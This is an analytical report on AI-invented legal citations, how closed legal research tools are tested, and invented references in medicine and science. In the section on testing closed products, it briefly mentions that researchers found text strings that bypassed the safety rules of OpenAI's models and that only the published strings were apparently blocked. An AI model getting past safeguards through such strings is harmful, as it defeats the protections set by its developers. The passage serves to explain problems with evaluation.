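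The study then combined the two kinds of model by accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed. On the questions used for this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but unnecessary reviews by a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The study compares such policies with a simple formula:

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Here k is the number of unnecessary reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. Per 100 questions, the combination avoids 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 reviews, so it is better whenever k is above 9.7/9.0, or about 1.1. A review takes a lawyer a few minutes and a wrong citation can lead to a fine, so k is probably much higher in court work.

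### False citations in judges' orders

Judges have also issued decisions containing false material. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. He withdrew the opinion in July after a lawyer for the company pointed out a series of errors, including misattributed quotations. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that his corrected opinion in August reached the same result.

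Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his rules, and that an early draft had gone onto the public docket by mistake. His staff normally put each opinion through several reviews and a citation-checking tool, but had not done so with this draft.

On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order in a challenge to a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges, then replaced it three days later. Wingate (2025) gave a similar explanation, saying that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order and that it was issued without the usual review. Between them, the two judges' orders misquoted state law, named people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley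 Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. The printout proves that the case exists and gives the reviewer the text, but the reviewer still has to read it. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated his later injunction in the same case and ordered the case reassigned. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his orders had also cited a nonexistent case.

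Eleven days after Wingate's first order, the federal courts sent interim guidance to all judges and staff. It recommends independently verifying everything an AI tool produces (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025).

False citations can also reach an order through a lawyer, because in many American courts one side's lawyer drafts the order and the judge signs it. In Georgia, a woman asked a court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice of the case by publication. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, appeared to have drafted the order.

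The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not respond to the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could (Judge Watkins, *Shahid v. Esaam*, 2025). Appeals courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law if they have no transcript of the original hearing. The wife had not supplied one, but the two invented cases were enough to overcome the presumption.

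A year later, the same court found at least one invented case in another order that a lawyer had drafted and a judge had signed. It called it "regrettable" that the trial court had not noticed, according to EDRM's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026).

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a California court order that survived even though everyone eventually learned that it cited invented cases. A man wanted visits with a dog named Kyra, and the opposing lawyer cited two nonexistent cases against him. His own side then drafted the order recording his loss, with both cases in it, and a court commissioner signed it. He raised the problem only on appeal, and the opposing lawyer insisted that the cases were real.

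The appeals court ruled in March 2026 that the trial court was wrong to rely on fictional cases, but that the man had objected too late, according to the ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*. The court fined the lawyer who cited them $5,000. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* reports that the court also warned judges to verify authorities before signing an order. Lawyers on both sides and the commissioner had all handled the citations, and any of them could have discovered the problem by looking up two cases.

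A month before that ruling, Mixon (2026) argued in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* that invented authority should always lead to reversal. Mixon, an attorney at another California appeals court, reasons that judges cannot review a decision that rests on nonexistent cases. Such a rule would protect people whose lawyers miss a fake case, but it would also let a lawyer who noticed one keep quiet and use it to overturn a loss. Some reversals would not change the outcome, since a judge can reach the same result without the false material, as Neals did. Requiring judges or their staff to look up every case before signing would prevent more of the harm, though it would take some staff time.

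### Invented cases in legal databases

Neals and Wingate removed their faulty orders from public view partly so that nobody would cite them. But judges who punish lawyers for citing invented cases often name those cases in their rulings, which Westlaw and LexisNexis then publish. Both companies briefly loaded the fake *Varghese* opinion from *Mata* as ordinary text, then began adding warnings to rulings that name invented cases.

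By June 5, 2026, Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, according to the UNC Law Library. Westlaw tells readers that the citations are unverified and probably came from an AI tool, and that it has not linked them. Lexis was introducing a pink triangle with an exclamation mark, and planned to let users jump to each suspect citation and see what was wrong with it. Both companies have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation.

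The warnings work best when the judge has already exposed the fake case. When a judge unknowingly relies on an invented case in an order, as in *Shahid*, nothing alerts the publisher until somebody complains.

A later AI tool could in principle present one of these cases as real. If the tool retrieves only the passage that names the fake case and describes its supposed holding, it may leave out a warning at the top of the ruling. The language model would then receive a plausible citation from a genuine court opinion. Publishers could prevent this by attaching the warning to every passage or removing the invented citations from the text that the tool searches.

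Automatic checkers could make a similar mistake. When CourtListener had no copy of a case, Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 agent sometimes looked for other opinions that cited it. This is a sensible way to confirm a real case that is missing from a free collection, but it could also have confirmed the two invented cases cited in the *Shahid* order if that order had been online.

The evidence that fake cases spread in this way is thin. The UNC Law Library found that courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one other court had cited *Varghese*, the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher*, which used it as an example of an invented case. This is reassuring about judges, but *Varghese* is probably the best-known fake case in American law, and the copy attached to *Mata* has a watermark warning against citing it. An obscure fake case in a routine order has neither the fame nor the watermark to alert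 readers. The count also covers only citations by courts, not what AI tools retrieve. Researchers could test the tools by asking them about the invented cases in decisions that Westlaw and Lexis have already marked.

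## Testing a closed product

A researcher who wanted to try those invented cases on Westlaw's or Lexis's AI tools would need an account and permission to use it for testing. Anyone can download an open language model and ask it thousands of questions overnight, but the legal products run on the publishers' own servers, so the publishers decide who may test them. The publishers also see every question and can change the software at any time.

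### Getting access

Lexis+ AI was open to law schools in early 2024, but Westlaw's AI tool was not, as LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* pointed out. This is partly why Lexis+ AI had a published hallucination rate before its main rival did. A company that opens its product to researchers risks bad publicity that a closed competitor avoids, at least for a while.

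An account does not give a tester the right to automate testing. LexisNexis's terms for the Netherlands (2023) prohibited access by "mechanical, programmatic, robotic, scripted or any other automated means". Magesh and colleagues cite a similar ban as one reason their test had only 202 questions. LexisNexis now also forbids customers from letting any AI agent but its own query the service without written permission. Such rules make the database harder for competitors to copy, but they also mean that outside testers must enter every question by hand.

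The company being tested also receives each question, and could correct those particular answers without fixing the underlying fault. Magesh and colleagues give an example from AI security, in which researchers found strings of text that bypassed the safety rules of OpenAI's models. OpenAI appeared to block the published strings, but others still worked. Magesh and colleagues withheld a random half of their own questions from publication so that future models could not learn them from the published data, but LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had already received all 202.

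### Who was missing from the Vals report

Vals AI avoided some of these problems by working with the vendors. It tested a product only with the vendor's explicit approval, and in return nearly all the vendors let its software submit the questions automatically. None of the vendors saw the questions in advance, but any of them could refuse to be tested.

Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and vLex were missing from the October 2025 report on legal research. Spokespeople for Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis confirmed that neither had opted in but gave no reason, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). vLex agreed to take part but then withdrew Vincent AI, saying the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools. It said it would consider future studies that suited its product better.

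The large publishers had the chance to take part. After the first Vals report in February 2025, some vendors complained that they had not heard about it in time. Vals then invited any vendor to join, as LawNext's *Vals AI Issues Open Call for Vendors to Participate* (2025) reported, and contacted the makers of the most widely used research tools. LexisNexis had withdrawn Lexis+ AI from every part of the February study except legal research, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Vals postponed that part and made it a separate report, but LexisNexis did not take part in that either. Harvey was also absent. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that Harvey had only recently begun to offer legal research through its agreement with LexisNexis.

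Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) suggests that a well-known company has more to lose from a comparison, because coming second by a single point can make a bad headline. Companies also complain that their products have changed by the time the results appear, which in this case was three months later. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to the smaller companies that took part.

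Both large publishers have cited outside tests that favored them. LexisNexis advertised the finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, while disputing the same study's hallucination rate. Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four of the seven tasks in the February study, where it scored highest for summarizing documents. Its *Benchmarking and Evaluating AI Solutions in Legal Work* cites that study and says benchmarking lets law firms "move beyond vendor-speak to hard facts".

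Letting companies withdraw from a test can make a group of products look better than it is. If the companies that expect low scores leave, the average score rises even though no product has improved. Vals could reduce this effect by publishing the list of participants before testing begins and recording every later withdrawal.

### The publishers' case

The publishers' best argument is that a test's questions may differ from the ones customers ask. The effect can be large:

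overall error rate = share of routine questions × error rate on them + share of hard questions × error rate on them

A hypothetical tool gets 5% of routine questions and 35% of hard ones wrong. If 15% of customers' questions are hard, they see an error rate of 9.5%. A researcher whose test is 80% hard questions finds a rate of 29%. Both figures are correct, and they are not far from the two sides' figures for Westlaw's tool in 2024. The choice of questions could therefore produce such a gap, but this example is not evidence that it did so in Westlaw's case.

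The publishers could do much to settle the matter by releasing the mix of questions they receive, as Magesh and colleagues recommend. Researchers could then calculate a rate for each type of question and weight it by how often customers ask that type.

LexisNexis also argues that it has far more data than any outsider. In a statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), it cited hundreds of thousands of answers rated by its legal experts. But the company said it used these ratings to tune its models, so a score based on those answers would probably be too high. Thomson Reuters described its internal test as covering hundreds of questions, so that test may have been no larger than the Stanford and Yale one.

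Colbert makes a different argument for Thomson Reuters in *AI on Trial Legal Products and Their Intended Use*, writing that the tools' answers should never replace a thorough research process. By that standard, the relevant measure is the number of errors that remain after a lawyer has checked the answer. Schwarcz and colleagues measured this with law students, but neither publisher seems to have released such a study of its own research tool.

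The company also wants researchers to agree on benchmarks and definitions with the industry. Publishers know which questions lawyers ask, so their advice would be useful, but they should not have the final say over what counts as an error, because the measured error rate depends heavily on that definition. Magesh and colleagues note that audits led by vendors of facial recognition and hiring software missed serious problems with accuracy and fairness.

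### Designing a sound test

For a sound test, researchers would first preregister the questions and the grading rules. They may still need to make small changes later. Magesh and colleagues reworded a few questions that had not drawn a factual answer. They marked these questions in their data and reported that leaving them out made almost no difference to the hallucination rates.

The test should use two sets of questions and report the results separately. A random sample of real questions, with clients' details removed, would show how often users get wrong answers. A set of deliberately hard questions would show where the tool fails. The law firms' questions in the Vals study are closer to everyday practice than a bar exam but are not a random sample, since the firms chose which ones to send. The study also left out research for court filings. Tara Waters, a consultant who works with Vals,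 told Artificial Lawyer that public chatbots have caused the biggest problems in that area.

Lawyers should grade the answers without knowing which product wrote them. Vals removed links that would have identified a product, and it sent every answer that scored zero to an extra grader. But it averaged the grades for each answer, which hides how often the graders disagreed. Testers should also publish the level of agreement between graders.

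Grading mistakes matter most when a product makes few errors. Suppose a tool gets 1% of answers wrong, and graders catch 90% of those errors but also mark 2% of the correct answers as wrong. They will report an error rate of 2.9% (0.9% from real errors and 2.0% from false alarms), nearly three times the true rate. A third lawyer should therefore review every answer marked wrong before it counts as an error.

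The answer key can contain mistakes too. Vals found two questions that named the wrong jurisdiction. It corrected one and asked it again, but had to drop the other because the vendors had already cut off Vals's access. The lawyers and three of the four AI products had identified the mistake in the dropped question and answered for the right jurisdiction. Gaps in the Labor Department's tables made Afane and colleagues' own tool look worse than it was. Experts should recheck the key wherever any tested product disagrees with it. They should also recheck a sample of the answers that match the key, because a product and the key can share a mistake.

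A human baseline is useful only if the people work under realistic conditions. Artificial Lawyer suggests that the lawyers in the Vals study would have done much better if a supervising partner had sent back weak answers. A better design would compare lawyers using their normal tools, lawyers who also have the AI product, and the product alone. Each group would need enough time to finish the work properly.

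Graders should also record how much harm each error could do. Serious errors are rarer, so their rate is harder to measure. If seven of 202 answers contain a serious error, the measured rate is 3.5%, but the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice that.

### How many questions are enough

For an error rate p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

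For Lexis+ AI in 2024, p was 0.17 and n was 202, so the margin was 1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 / 202), or 5.2 percentage points. The true rate on questions of this kind was probably between 12% and 22%. Because of the square root, a tester needs four times as many questions to halve the margin.

The formula fails when the graders find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead ask how high the true rate could be without making a perfect score very unlikely. If the rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives:

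highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the graders find no errors in 300 answers, the tool's highest plausible error rate is just under 1%. A tool that gets one answer in a hundred wrong would still answer all 300 questions correctly about 5% of the time. If the graders find one error, the highest plausible rate rises to about 1.6%.

| What the tester wants to show | Questions needed |
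|---|---|
| A rate near 17%, within 5 points | about 220 |
| A rate near 17%, within 2 points | about 1,360 |
| A rate near 17%, within 1 point | about 5,420 |
| A rate below 1%, if no errors appear | about 300 |
| A rate below 0.1%, if no errors appear | about 3,000 |

These figures hold only if each question is a separate piece of evidence. Afane and colleagues produced their 1,647 questions by repeating 40 questions for different states, and a tool that misunderstands one of the 40 may get it wrong for many states. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the 1,647 would provide only as much information as about 330 independent questions for estimating how the tool would do on a new topic.

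No sample can prove that a product is "hallucination-free", because a single error outside it would disprove the claim. After a perfect score on 300 questions, a company could say that its product's hallucination rate is probably below 1% on questions of that kind. A law firm that asks 50,000 such questions a year could still receive up to 500 wrong answers. Magesh and colleagues warn that companies risk false advertising lawsuits if they overstate what their tools can do.

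LexisNexis's narrower promise about linked citations is easier to support. Software can check every link against the database before the user sees it, so the company doesn't need to estimate the failure rate from a sample. Deciding whether the linked case supports the answer still takes legal judgment. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimated that expert work takes half an hour to an hour per question, so a 3,000-question test of one product would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours.

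### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to the version tested, and the publishers change their products often. In May 2024, LexisNexis told customers to expect improvements every week. On August 24, 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced its own language model, Thomson. If a publisher replaces the model behind a research tool, the old error rate may no longer apply, even if the product's name and interface stay the same.

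When a closed product's answers change, outsiders may not know why. During the 2024 study, Magesh and colleagues saw answers shift but could not tell whether the publisher had altered its software or OpenAI had altered the underlying model. Answers also vary from one run to the next, so Vals submitted each question at least three times. A version number on every answer would help both testers and lawyers.

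Repeating the whole test after every update would cost too much, but asking the same questions again makes a small test more informative. The tester counts the answers that the update corrected (b) and those that it made wrong (c), then calculates:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose the old version got 34 of 202 questions wrong, and an update corrects 20 of those but gets 8 others wrong that were right before. The error rate falls from 17% to 11%, and z is (20 − 8)/√(20 + 8), or 2.3. A value above 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tester had used a new set of 202 questions for the update and found the same two error rates, z would have been below 1.96.

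However, the vendor has already seen the repeated questions. Testers could use half old questions and half new ones, and become suspicious if the tool improves only on the old ones. Even so, a test of this size will usually miss small changes. A tester would need about 2,300 new questions per version to reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

### Who owns the material needed for checking

Graders need the law itself, and much of it is free. CourtListener and Harvard's Caselaw Access Project offer millions of court decisions. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* that a state cannot claim copyright in annotations its legislature publishes as part of its official code, even though a LexisNexis company had written them.

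The free collections do not replace a citator, so a researcher who tests LexisNexis's and Thomson Reuters' products will probably need a subscription from at least one of the two companies to grade the answers.

Copyright also restricts the use of West's headnotes. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes are original enough for copyright (Judge Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). It also rejected ROSS's claim of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

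ROSS, a startup, built a search engine to answer legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, labeled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial court found that 2,243 headnotes had clearly been copied. The appeals court held that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it.

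Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees it as a warning to companies that make generative AI. But ROSS's product did not generate text, so other courts could treat generative AI companies differently. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force for headnotes, because West tells its editors to be brief and accurate and generally to follow the court's language.

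The ruling matters to testers because ROSS's memos closely resemble a benchmark. A researcher who turned headnotes into test questions and treated the linked passages as the right answers would be copying similar material. The researcher would have a stronger legal position than ROSS, since a published test does not compete with Westlaw for customers, but the court did not consider such a case. It also did not rule on the Key Number System, because ROSS never disputed its originality. Researchers can avoid the risk by writing questions directly from the opinions, though this takes more of an expert's time.

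### Shared benchmarks and what buyers can ask for

In its reply to the 2024 study, Thomson Reuters proposed a consortium to build and maintain legal benchmarks, and said it was in early talks with the Stanford researchers. Nothing public seems to have come of this. Most of the shared tests that do exist cover general language models rather than the publishers' research products:

- **LegalBench** is an open collection of legal reasoning tasks. In October 2026 Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* compared 149 models, and the top three were within 0.3 points of one another at about 88%. Most of the tasks supply the text to analyze, so they don't test whether a product can find the right law.
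- **Law firms' benchmarks** cover other countries. Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)* uses 50 hard questions from ten practice areas. Allens, an Australian firm, found that models still had trouble with citations and mixed the law of larger countries into answers about Australia.
- **A test of help for the public** from Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures covered 23 models. They explained the law better than they referred people to local services, where they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026).

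Law librarians and law school staff helped choose the types of question and grade the answers for the Vals research report. In *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, Waters says that Vals plans to automate more of the process and test more often, but will still need people to review and score the answers.

Bar associations have mostly issued guidance. New York's and California's tell lawyers to understand the risks and benefits of the technology they use. Magesh and colleagues point out that lawyers can't do this for a particular product if its maker publishes no error rates. They suggest the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a model. For its facial recognition tests, companies submit their software to NIST, which runs it on images the companies never see. This would be harder in law because a research tool depends on a huge database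 that changes daily. A publisher could still give an independent tester a fixed version of its tool and agree not to keep the test questions.

Until such a body exists, buyers have to do much of the testing. The law firm Paul Weiss evaluated Harvey but published no figures, so other firms learned little from its work. It later contributed questions to the Vals report, which helped more people. Contracts for these products are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many buyers negotiate terms on accuracy. The problems that testers have met suggest several that would be worth having:

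- permission to run automated tests and publish the results
- notice before the publisher changes the model or the search system
- continued access to the old version for long enough to compare the two
- a record of the passages behind each answer
- a written definition of any accuracy or hallucination rate that the publisher quotes

A firm with a thousand lawyers may be able to insist on such terms and pay people to run the tests, but a solo lawyer almost certainly can't and depends on larger buyers to publish their results.

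## Medicine, science and public information

Doctors, scientists and voters also ask AI tools what authoritative sources say. Whether anyone notices a wrong answer depends partly on the field, and law has several features that help to expose errors:

- a collection of texts that people can cite, such as statutes and court opinions
- a unique identifier for each text, such as 540 U.S. 443
- citators, which show when a text has lost its force
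- an opponent with a strong reason to check
- judges who publish the errors they find
- a person who signs the document and answers for what is in it

No other field here has all six.

| Feature | Medicine | Science | News and voting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citable texts | Papers, guidelines, drug labels | Papers | News articles, official election pages |
| Unique identifiers | Yes for papers, less often for guidelines | Yes for most papers | Web addresses, but the page behind one can change |
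| Citator | Retraction notices and guideline updates | Retraction notices | None |
| Opponent | Rarely | Reviewers and rivals, with weaker motives | Nobody else sees the answer |
| Published findings of error | Occasionally, after a patient is harmed | Retractions and corrections | Only from researchers and journalists |
| Responsible signer | The treating doctor | The paper's authors | Nobody signs a chatbot's answer |

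Medicine and science have excellent libraries but no equivalent of the opposing lawyer who looks for mistakes. Voting rules are law, so chatbots make some of the same mistakes about them as legal research tools do, but voters usually have to find the mistakes themselves.

### Whether medical sources support the answers

The US Preventive Services Task Force is an expert panel whose advice many American doctors follow. In 2016 it advised people in their sixties with a raised cardiovascular risk to decide with their doctors whether to take a daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. In 2022 it recommended against starting at 60 or older. An AI tool that quoted the 2016 advice accurately but presented it as current would repeat the mistake Lexis+ AI made with *Casey*.

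A doctor relying on such an answer needs to know whether the source exists, supports the statement and is good enough for the decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health misinformation, points out that a list of citations often shows only that the sources exist. The 2016 advice exists and supports the statement, but it is out of date.

SourceCheckup, a method published in 2025, tests whether the sources cited in a medical answer support its statements. It splits the answer into individual statements and has a language model compare each one with the cited pages. Researchers applied it to seven models' answers to 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o did better with web search, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support.

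Those models are now old, and a statement without support can still be true. A single unsupported statement was also enough for a whole answer to count as not fully supported, so the 50% to 90% range makes the problem look worse than the 30% figure does. Still, the result matches the legal one, and *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* also warns that medical answers built on retrieval can contain false statements.

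### Tests of clinical search tools

OpenEvidence is a search assistant for clinicians that answers questions from the medical literature. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 prompts and checked all 4,979 references in its answers. They could not confirm that any was fabricated and found three attribution errors. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies, also reports that the product avoided fabricated citations. In that review, OpenEvidence did best on structured questions that guidelines cover, and its accuracy varied in complex cases.

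If the references were independent, zero fabrications in 4,979 would put the highest plausible fabrication rate at about 0.06%. That result is impressive by the standard of LexisNexis's narrow promise about its linked citations. But Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the answers. Answers averaged 33 references, so a doctor spending one minute on each reference would need more than half an hour to check one answer.

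Tests of the answers themselves have produced contradictory rankings. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and an AI version of UpToDate, a reference work that doctors have used for decades. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while the two specialist tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The general-purpose models also did better on questions from practicing physicians.

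Both companies objected, much as the legal publishers had in 2024. Spichak (2026), in a news article for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports that OpenEvidence complained of data contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers had released their grading rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set of physicians' questions. OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product.

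In another comparison, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 for accuracy, usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness. The 149 practicing physicians judged answers to questions from their own specialties without knowing which tool had written them. The comparison used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence and 187 from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. On the 620 physician questions, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 to 39 percentage points.

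The choice of questions may explain part of the reversal, since OpenEvidence presumably designs its product around what its users ask. It can't explain all of it, because both studies used HealthBench, and OpenEvidence trailed on it in one and led in the other. The studies also graded answers differently, and the *Nature Medicine* researchers submitted their paper in December 2025, so the product may have improved after they tested it. Neither study shows how often a doctor receives a wrong answer. A physician can prefer one answer to another when both contain an error, and the *Nature Medicine* scores measure performance against an answer key or rubric.

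Doctors usually check a model's medical answers against their own knowledge. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports interviews with primary care doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, who said they relied on what they already knew, reread the answer, asked the model more questions and followed their gut feeling. Some also looked at whether the cited sources were reliable, which they said gave them a sense of security. But doctors who don't read the cited passage could easily trust a misgrounded answer, because an article in a respected journal may not support the claim it is cited for. Patients usually don't have a doctor's training to draw on, and *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns that a wrong or invented reference may mislead the very patients who try to check.

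### How regulators treat medical software

Legal research tools need no government approval before they go on sale, but some medical software does, depending largely on what its maker says it is for. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside medical device rules if its maker does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even when millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some advisory software for health professionals from medical device rules. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients does not qualify. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its interpretation, saying it would not enforce the device rules against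 certain tools that give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

Under the American test, a product that shows its sources has a better case for avoiding FDA review. But a doctor can review the basis for an answer only if the cited sources are the basis for it. The SourceCheckup results suggest that regulators should ask for evidence that the references support the statements and that doctors have time to read them.

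The European Union has no similar exemption for software that shows its reasons. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess the maker's evidence before the product goes on sale. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in such devices, but they do not yet apply. European law therefore gives the outside body, but not independent researchers, a right to examine the maker's evidence. No buyer of Lexis+ or CoCounsel has a comparable right.

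### Invented references in scientific papers

Science has the best measurements of invented references, because most papers list their references in a standard form and large free databases index the papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free collection of published biomedical articles, and from three archives of preprints, which are papers shared before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

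The researchers first searched two large databases for each title, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, leaving 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked those up in Google Scholar. Some real references still failed to match because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases, so the researchers did not call every failure an invention. They used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline:

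estimated share invented = share unmatched now − share unmatched before ChatGPT

The actual calculation uses a regression based on this idea. By August 2025, the estimated share had reached 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

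The method can't show that a particular reference is fake, but it avoids blaming AI for errors that people were already making. It probably also misses some invented references. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, and they found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. An invented reference that several authors copied could therefore pass as real. Liu and colleagues' checking agent could make the same mistake with invented cases.

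Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and reported a smaller estimate in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate rose tenfold but was still only 0.36%.

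Both audits found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, but their estimates of the number of papers affected differ widely. In all four of Zhao and colleagues' collections, the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by at least two percentage points, about nine times the 0.22% of papers that Topaz's group identified in 2025. Topaz's group used AI to separate fabrications from formatting problems such as shortened titles, and may have excluded many doubtful cases. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would be too high if another cause of failed matches had grown since 2022. The audits are therefore much stronger evidence that the problem is growing than of how many papers it affects.

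*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) shows how inaccurate such a count can be. The first version reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any work. The second version corrected this result after a new audit. When software extracts references from a PDF, a lost space can break a real identifier so that it looks invented, and a fragment of a table can look like a reference to a missing work.

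### Why reviewers miss them

In December 2025, the AI-detection company GPTZero reported 50 hallucinated citations in papers under review for ICLR, a leading AI conference. Reviewers had rated some of those papers eight out of ten. GPTZero then scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, another leading conference, and reported 100 invented citations in 51 of them, or about 1%. At least three people had reviewed each of those 51 papers. GPTZero sells the checker it used, and Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR hired the company to examine future submissions. But GPTZero's NeurIPS count may well be low, since a separate academic audit of the 2025 NeurIPS conference found at least two likely invented citations in roughly 5% of papers.

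Reviewers volunteer their time and look mainly at a paper's methods and results. Unlike an opposing lawyer, they gain little from finding a false reference. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, although the papers that moderators rejected contained them at 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained. If both rates applied to the same papers, about two-thirds of nonexistent references would pass moderation and appear in a journal.

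Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. As in law, less experienced authors and small teams were more likely to be responsible. Senior authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on similar unaffected papers. Real scientists named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 58.3% more citations than scientists named in comparable real references. Language models also did better on famous court cases, so a bias toward well-known names may affect what people in both fields find and cite.

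Penalties are becoming harsher. arXiv now bans researchers for a year if they submit a paper with references made up by AI, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Mind Matters' *Bogus AI-gen citations are multiplying rapidly in research*. The ban gives researchers a reason to check their references, but arXiv can enforce it only if someone finds the fake ones.

Zhao and colleagues call science "arguably the best-case domain" for detecting hallucinations, and expect invented material to be more common in less organized fields, including legal filings. Science has better free databases than law, but court filings also use structured citations. A judge and a motivated opponent read them, and the signer may be fined. Nobody has a comparable error rate for all court filings, so the claim about law is a guess. The comparison with government reports and company documents is more convincing, because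 many of those have no index and no opponent looking for errors.

### Retraction notices and citators

Science's closest equivalent to a red flag in Shepard's is the retraction notice, which a journal issues to withdraw a paper for serious error or misconduct. Databases collect these notices, and a research tool could check every source against them before answering.

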